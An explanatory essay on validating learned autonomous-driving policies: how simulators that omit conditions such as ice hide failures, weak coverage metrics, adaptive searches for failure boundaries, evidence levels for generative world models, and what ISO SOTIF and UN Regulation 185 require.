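Suppose a driving policy completes a million independent simulated journeys without a crash. Its true crash rate in that simulator is very probably below 3 in a million. But the simulator has no ice, while one real journey in 1,000 meets ice and the policy crashes on half of those. The real crash rate is

$$p = (1 - q)\,p_{\text{sim}} + q\,p_{\text{ice}}$$

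where $q$ is the share of journeys with ice, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ and $p_{\text{ice}}$ are the crash rates without and with it. The ice term alone comes to 500 crashes in a million journeys. Another billion simulated journeys would improve the estimate of $p_{\text{sim}}$ but provide no information about $p_{\text{ice}}$.

Developers often test a policy on simulated scenes held out of training. This can reveal that the policy has memorised its training scenes, but the held-out scenes omit whatever the simulator omits. Hodge and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as the closed-world assumption, the belief that training, test and operating data all come from the same distribution. They call for separate datasets and independent testers before deployment. Independent testers add little if they use the developers' simulator with its original settings.

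### Vary what training held fixed

The J-turn study, in which acceptance fell to 16.9%, is mainly a proposal for a different way of testing. Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose their test parameters by working backwards from physical limits. One of these is the friction circle:

$$\sqrt{F_x^2 + F_y^2} \le \mu F_z$$

Here $F_x$ is a tyre's braking or driving force, $F_y$ its sideways force and $F_z$ the load on it. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.8, a tyre braking with a force of half its load can still produce a sideways force of 62% of its load for steering. With a coefficient of 0.5, the same braking leaves no sideways force for steering. The controller's training objective did not include friction, so the researchers varied it.

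For each limit, they asked how the manoeuvre could break it, which measurement would reveal that, which command would cause it and which condition would make that command more likely. For a car on black ice, the limit is the distance to the obstacle, and the measurement to watch is the difference between the braking requested and the braking achieved. The unsafe command is to start braking at the distance that suits dry asphalt, and a frozen film that looks like water makes that command more likely. A tester would therefore vary the grip while keeping the camera image almost the same.

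The study also varied the time of day and how long the simulation ran after the manoeuvre, neither of which should matter. Acceptance was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night, which is some evidence that the test setup wasn't causing the failures.

This method still depends on what the engineers think to include. The model behind the J-turn parameters did not include sensor errors, actuator faults or other road users, so neither did the tests. The engineers who simulated Schiaparelli's descent left out the pulsing of its parachute, so they could hardly have varied it.

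The criteria for success also need to be independent of training. In the J-turn study, the test software's heading-based score counted 156 successes, but only 80 of those passed a stricter test that also checked whether the car was still sliding. The heading-based score also rejected 115 trials that the stricter test accepted, 73 of them only because resetting the scene had triggered a collision flag. For a car trained to make progress without collisions, a tester might measure how much grip remained when it stopped, because a car that stops 20 cm from a wall at the limit of its tyres still earns the full training reward.

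Finally, engineers need to run the same manoeuvre in the simulator and in reality. In the J-turn study, the simulated and real forces differed greatly, but the researchers report a close match in peak sideslip, the angle between where a car points and where it is going. The peak was 87.6 degrees for the real car and about 85 in simulation. This match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the real car had no sensor for sideslip. The researchers calculated it from the change in heading, assuming that the direction of travel stayed nearly constant. That calculation gives a peak near 90 degrees for any car that completes a 180-degree turn, since its heading passes through 90 on the way.

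The speeds also differed, peaking at 5.6 m/s in the real runs and 12.8 m/s in the simulated ones. Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute most of the difference in rotation rate to speed. But their two real runs, both slow, peaked at 40 and 128 degrees per second, so something other than speed must have differed between them. Simulating the real runs at their actual speeds would have made it easier to tell simulator error from the effect of driving faster.

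### A million combinations

If engineers test ten levels of each of six parameters, such as friction, speed, slope, curvature, visibility and load, there are a million combinations to try. At 30 seconds per simulated trial, one computer would need almost a year and 1,000 computers about eight hours. On a test track, at ten minutes per trial, the same combinations would take 19 years of continuous driving. Adding a seventh parameter with ten levels would multiply these times by ten.

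Changing one parameter at a time from a normal baseline takes only 55 trials, but it misses interactions. In the J-turn tests, turning further before counter-steering helped when the car started to steer at 10 m/s but prevented it from completing the turn when it started at 6 m/s. The best point to counter-steer therefore depended on the speed at which steering began, and vice versa.

Engineers therefore need some measure of how much they have tested, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. One that Chandra Shekar and colleagues use is the Scenario Coverage Index:

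$$\text{SCI} = \sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{N_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of levels tested for parameter $k$, $N_k$ is the number available, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. In the example with a million combinations, ten trials are enough for a perfect score. The engineers set all six parameters to their lowest level, then all six to the next level, and so on up to the tenth. Every level of every parameter has then appeared in a test, although 99.999% of the combinations have not.

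Random sampling avoids this problem but is slow to find rare failures. If the policy fails in 100 of the million combinations, 1,000 random trials have less than a 10% chance of finding any. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 trials.

### Searching for the edge of failure

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next trial. Chandra Shekar and colleagues propose a version that begins at the corners of the test space, where every parameter is at its lowest or highest level. With six parameters, there are 64 corners. If the system passes at one corner and fails at an adjacent one, the search tests the midpoint between them, then keeps halving the remaining gap until it finds two neighbouring levels with different results. With ten levels, this takes at most four trials. The search then samples the middle of the space and tests every neighbour of each accepted point,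 which traces the boundary of the safe region.

The researchers had already run all 1,152 J-turn trials, so they could replay the search and check it against the full results. The search stopped after 631 trials (55%) and found 181 of the 195 acceptable ones. The 14 it missed were in two small groups at high steering speeds. One group contained 12 acceptable trials out of 96, and the search tried 36 of the 96 without finding any. A random choice of 36 would have missed all 12 only about 0.2% of the time. The search probably did worse because it concentrated on the corners and on the neighbours of earlier successes.

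Missing those trials did no harm because the J-turn controller usually failed, and the isolated regions that the search missed were safe. A well-trained driving policy usually succeeds, so the same kind of search could miss an isolated region of failure. If both ends of an edge pass, the halving rule never tests the points between them. For example, a car might stop safely with all its wheels on dry asphalt or all on ice, yet spin when only the left wheels are on ice.

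Engineers might not notice that a search has missed part of the boundary between success and failure. The J-turn search found only 93% of that boundary but still had a perfect Scenario Coverage Index. The researchers could calculate the 93% only because they had run every trial, which nobody can do with a million combinations on a test track.

It therefore makes sense to keep part of the budget for random trials and part for an opponent trained to cause failures. Chandra Shekar and colleagues cite work in which adversarial vehicles reduced the testing needed by orders of magnitude. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks is also a good argument for using a trained opponent, since years of ordinary play had apparently not exposed it. But if the simulator doesn't include ice, the opponent can't find failures caused by ice either.

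### When the simulator is itself a neural network

Engineers can check a conventional simulator's equations against physics and measure its errors. A generative world model, by contrast, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict, as video, what would happen next. Developers have begun to evaluate policies with such models, so they may be relying on one untested network to assess whether another is safe. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that the world model needs to pass its own tests before it is used this way.

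Their main concern is the "action-coverage gap". A world model learns $p(o' \mid o, a)$, the probability of the next observation $o'$ given the current observation $o$ and an action $a$. The recordings used to train it contain mostly the actions that human drivers chose. If drivers braked gently in 9,990 of 10,000 recorded approaches to a junction, the model has only ten examples of any other action. A faulty policy is likely to choose actions that careful drivers avoided, so the model's predictions are least reliable for the faulty policies that the test is meant to catch.

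Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, and a model must satisfy each level before moving to the next.

| Level | What developers must show | What the model's verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Nothing |
| L1 | Different actions produce correspondingly different outcomes | Nothing yet about the real world |
| L2 | Outcomes are right within stated conditions and a stated time limit, and the model refuses inputs outside them | Valid within those limits |
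| L3 | Engineers can trace a failure to the simulator or to the policy | As L2, with failures outside the limits now visible |
| L4 | Simulated results correlate with real ones within the limits | Counts as safety evidence |

L4 needs care because simulated failure rates can be wrong even when they correlate perfectly with real ones. If two policies fail in 2% and 4% of simulated runs but 20% and 40% of real ones, the simulator ranks them correctly but understates both failure rates by a factor of ten.

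The researchers measured parts of the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips. Vista's video was more realistic by two of three measures, but Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% expected by chance. Epona's average error also stayed within half a lane's width for 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's. Developers who chose by appearance would have picked the model that followed commands less accurately. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the researchers generated Epona's clips themselves but used published clips for Vista, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

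Neither model could be used to judge the stop on black ice, because braking from 50 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.1 takes about 14 seconds, far longer than either time limit. The measure is also wrong for ice because it rewards a model for making the car follow the commanded path, which a car on ice often can't do. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models' reactions with measured physics. They add that general methods for detecting inputs outside a world model's limits don't yet exist, and that nobody has established whether their levels are sufficient or in the right order.

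Learned traffic simulators can also react unrealistically to cars they don't control. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested TrafficBots V1.5, a model that normally controls every vehicle in a scene, by making one car repeat its recorded movements while the model controlled the rest. In one scene, the recorded car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. By the paper's measures, realism dropped markedly in about 25% of 4,393 scenes. A driving policy trained in such a simulator would be penalized for stopping at the light, so it could learn to be less cautious. The paper proposes making randomly chosen vehicles follow their recorded paths while the simulator trains, so that it learns to react to cars it doesn't control.

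### What the rules require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one standard for hardware and software faults in vehicles, ISO 26262, and another for hazards that arise when a vehicle performs badly without a fault, ISO 21448. The latter, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), became a full standard in June 2022. Chandra Shekar and colleagues note that a learned controller on an unfamiliar surface falls under SOTIF because nothing has malfunctioned. The Cruise robotaxi's pullover does too. According to Oefinger and colleagues, SOTIF and related standards on test scenarios require developers to state the conditions in which they claim a system works, and to treat anything beyond those conditions as a source of risk.

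UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, UN Regulation 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems current state of play* (2026) explains that both apply to systems that do all of the driving within a defined operational design domain (ODD), including those that can ask a driver to take over. Both require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle-regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, describes drafts that rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

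Despite the June vote, Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Practical interpretation is also still developing. *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) describes draft guidance that was due for revision by September 2026, and a workshop on applying the rules first met on 15 October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A separate UN group on artificial intelligence plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

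Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes R185's provisions on testing. Foretellix sells software for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in a demanding interpretation. According to the quoted provisions, the safety case must explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and which metrics and targets the manufacturer used. The tests must include situations that require a fallback, and the evidence must extend to conditions beyond the ODD. Assessors consider simulation, track and road tests together.

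Much depends on what counts as reasonable. A manufacturer that chose the Scenario Coverage Index could reach a perfect score with ten trials out of a million, so an assessor would have to examine the metric as well as the result. The quoted provisions also address coverage of the ODD, not of what training left out. A proposed amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), comes closer to addressing those omissions. It would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, and a complete list for a simulator with only dry roads would include the lack of ice.

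Defining the operational design domain (ODD), monitoring it and showing that a system's confidence is reliable are separate duties. An icy street can lie within the ODD even if the simulator had no ice, so a car that checks only whether it is inside its ODD would not raise an alarm there. Only evidence about whether the car's confidence is reliable would directly address the failure in which it reports a 99% chance of stopping safely and then slides.

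The UN rules call for a defined ODD. They also provide for in-service monitoring, but this means collecting and reporting evidence once vehicles are on the road, not a car checking its own surroundings. The provision on fallbacks implies that a car must recognise at least some situations it can't handle. None of the provisions that Foretellix quotes requires a manufacturer to show that the system's confidence is reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Foretellix selected them because they concern coverage, so such a requirement could appear elsewhere in the regulation. It could also appear in ISO/PAS 8800 (artificial intelligence in road vehicles), UL 4600 (the safety of autonomous products) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning.

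Such a duty would be demanding but possible to meet. To support a claimed 99% success rate on one kind of ice with the usual 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need 299 independent trials without a failure. Other kinds of ice would need separate trials. For policies that report no probability, an assessor could instead test decisiveness by measuring how soon the car changes its plan when the brakes slow it less than they should.
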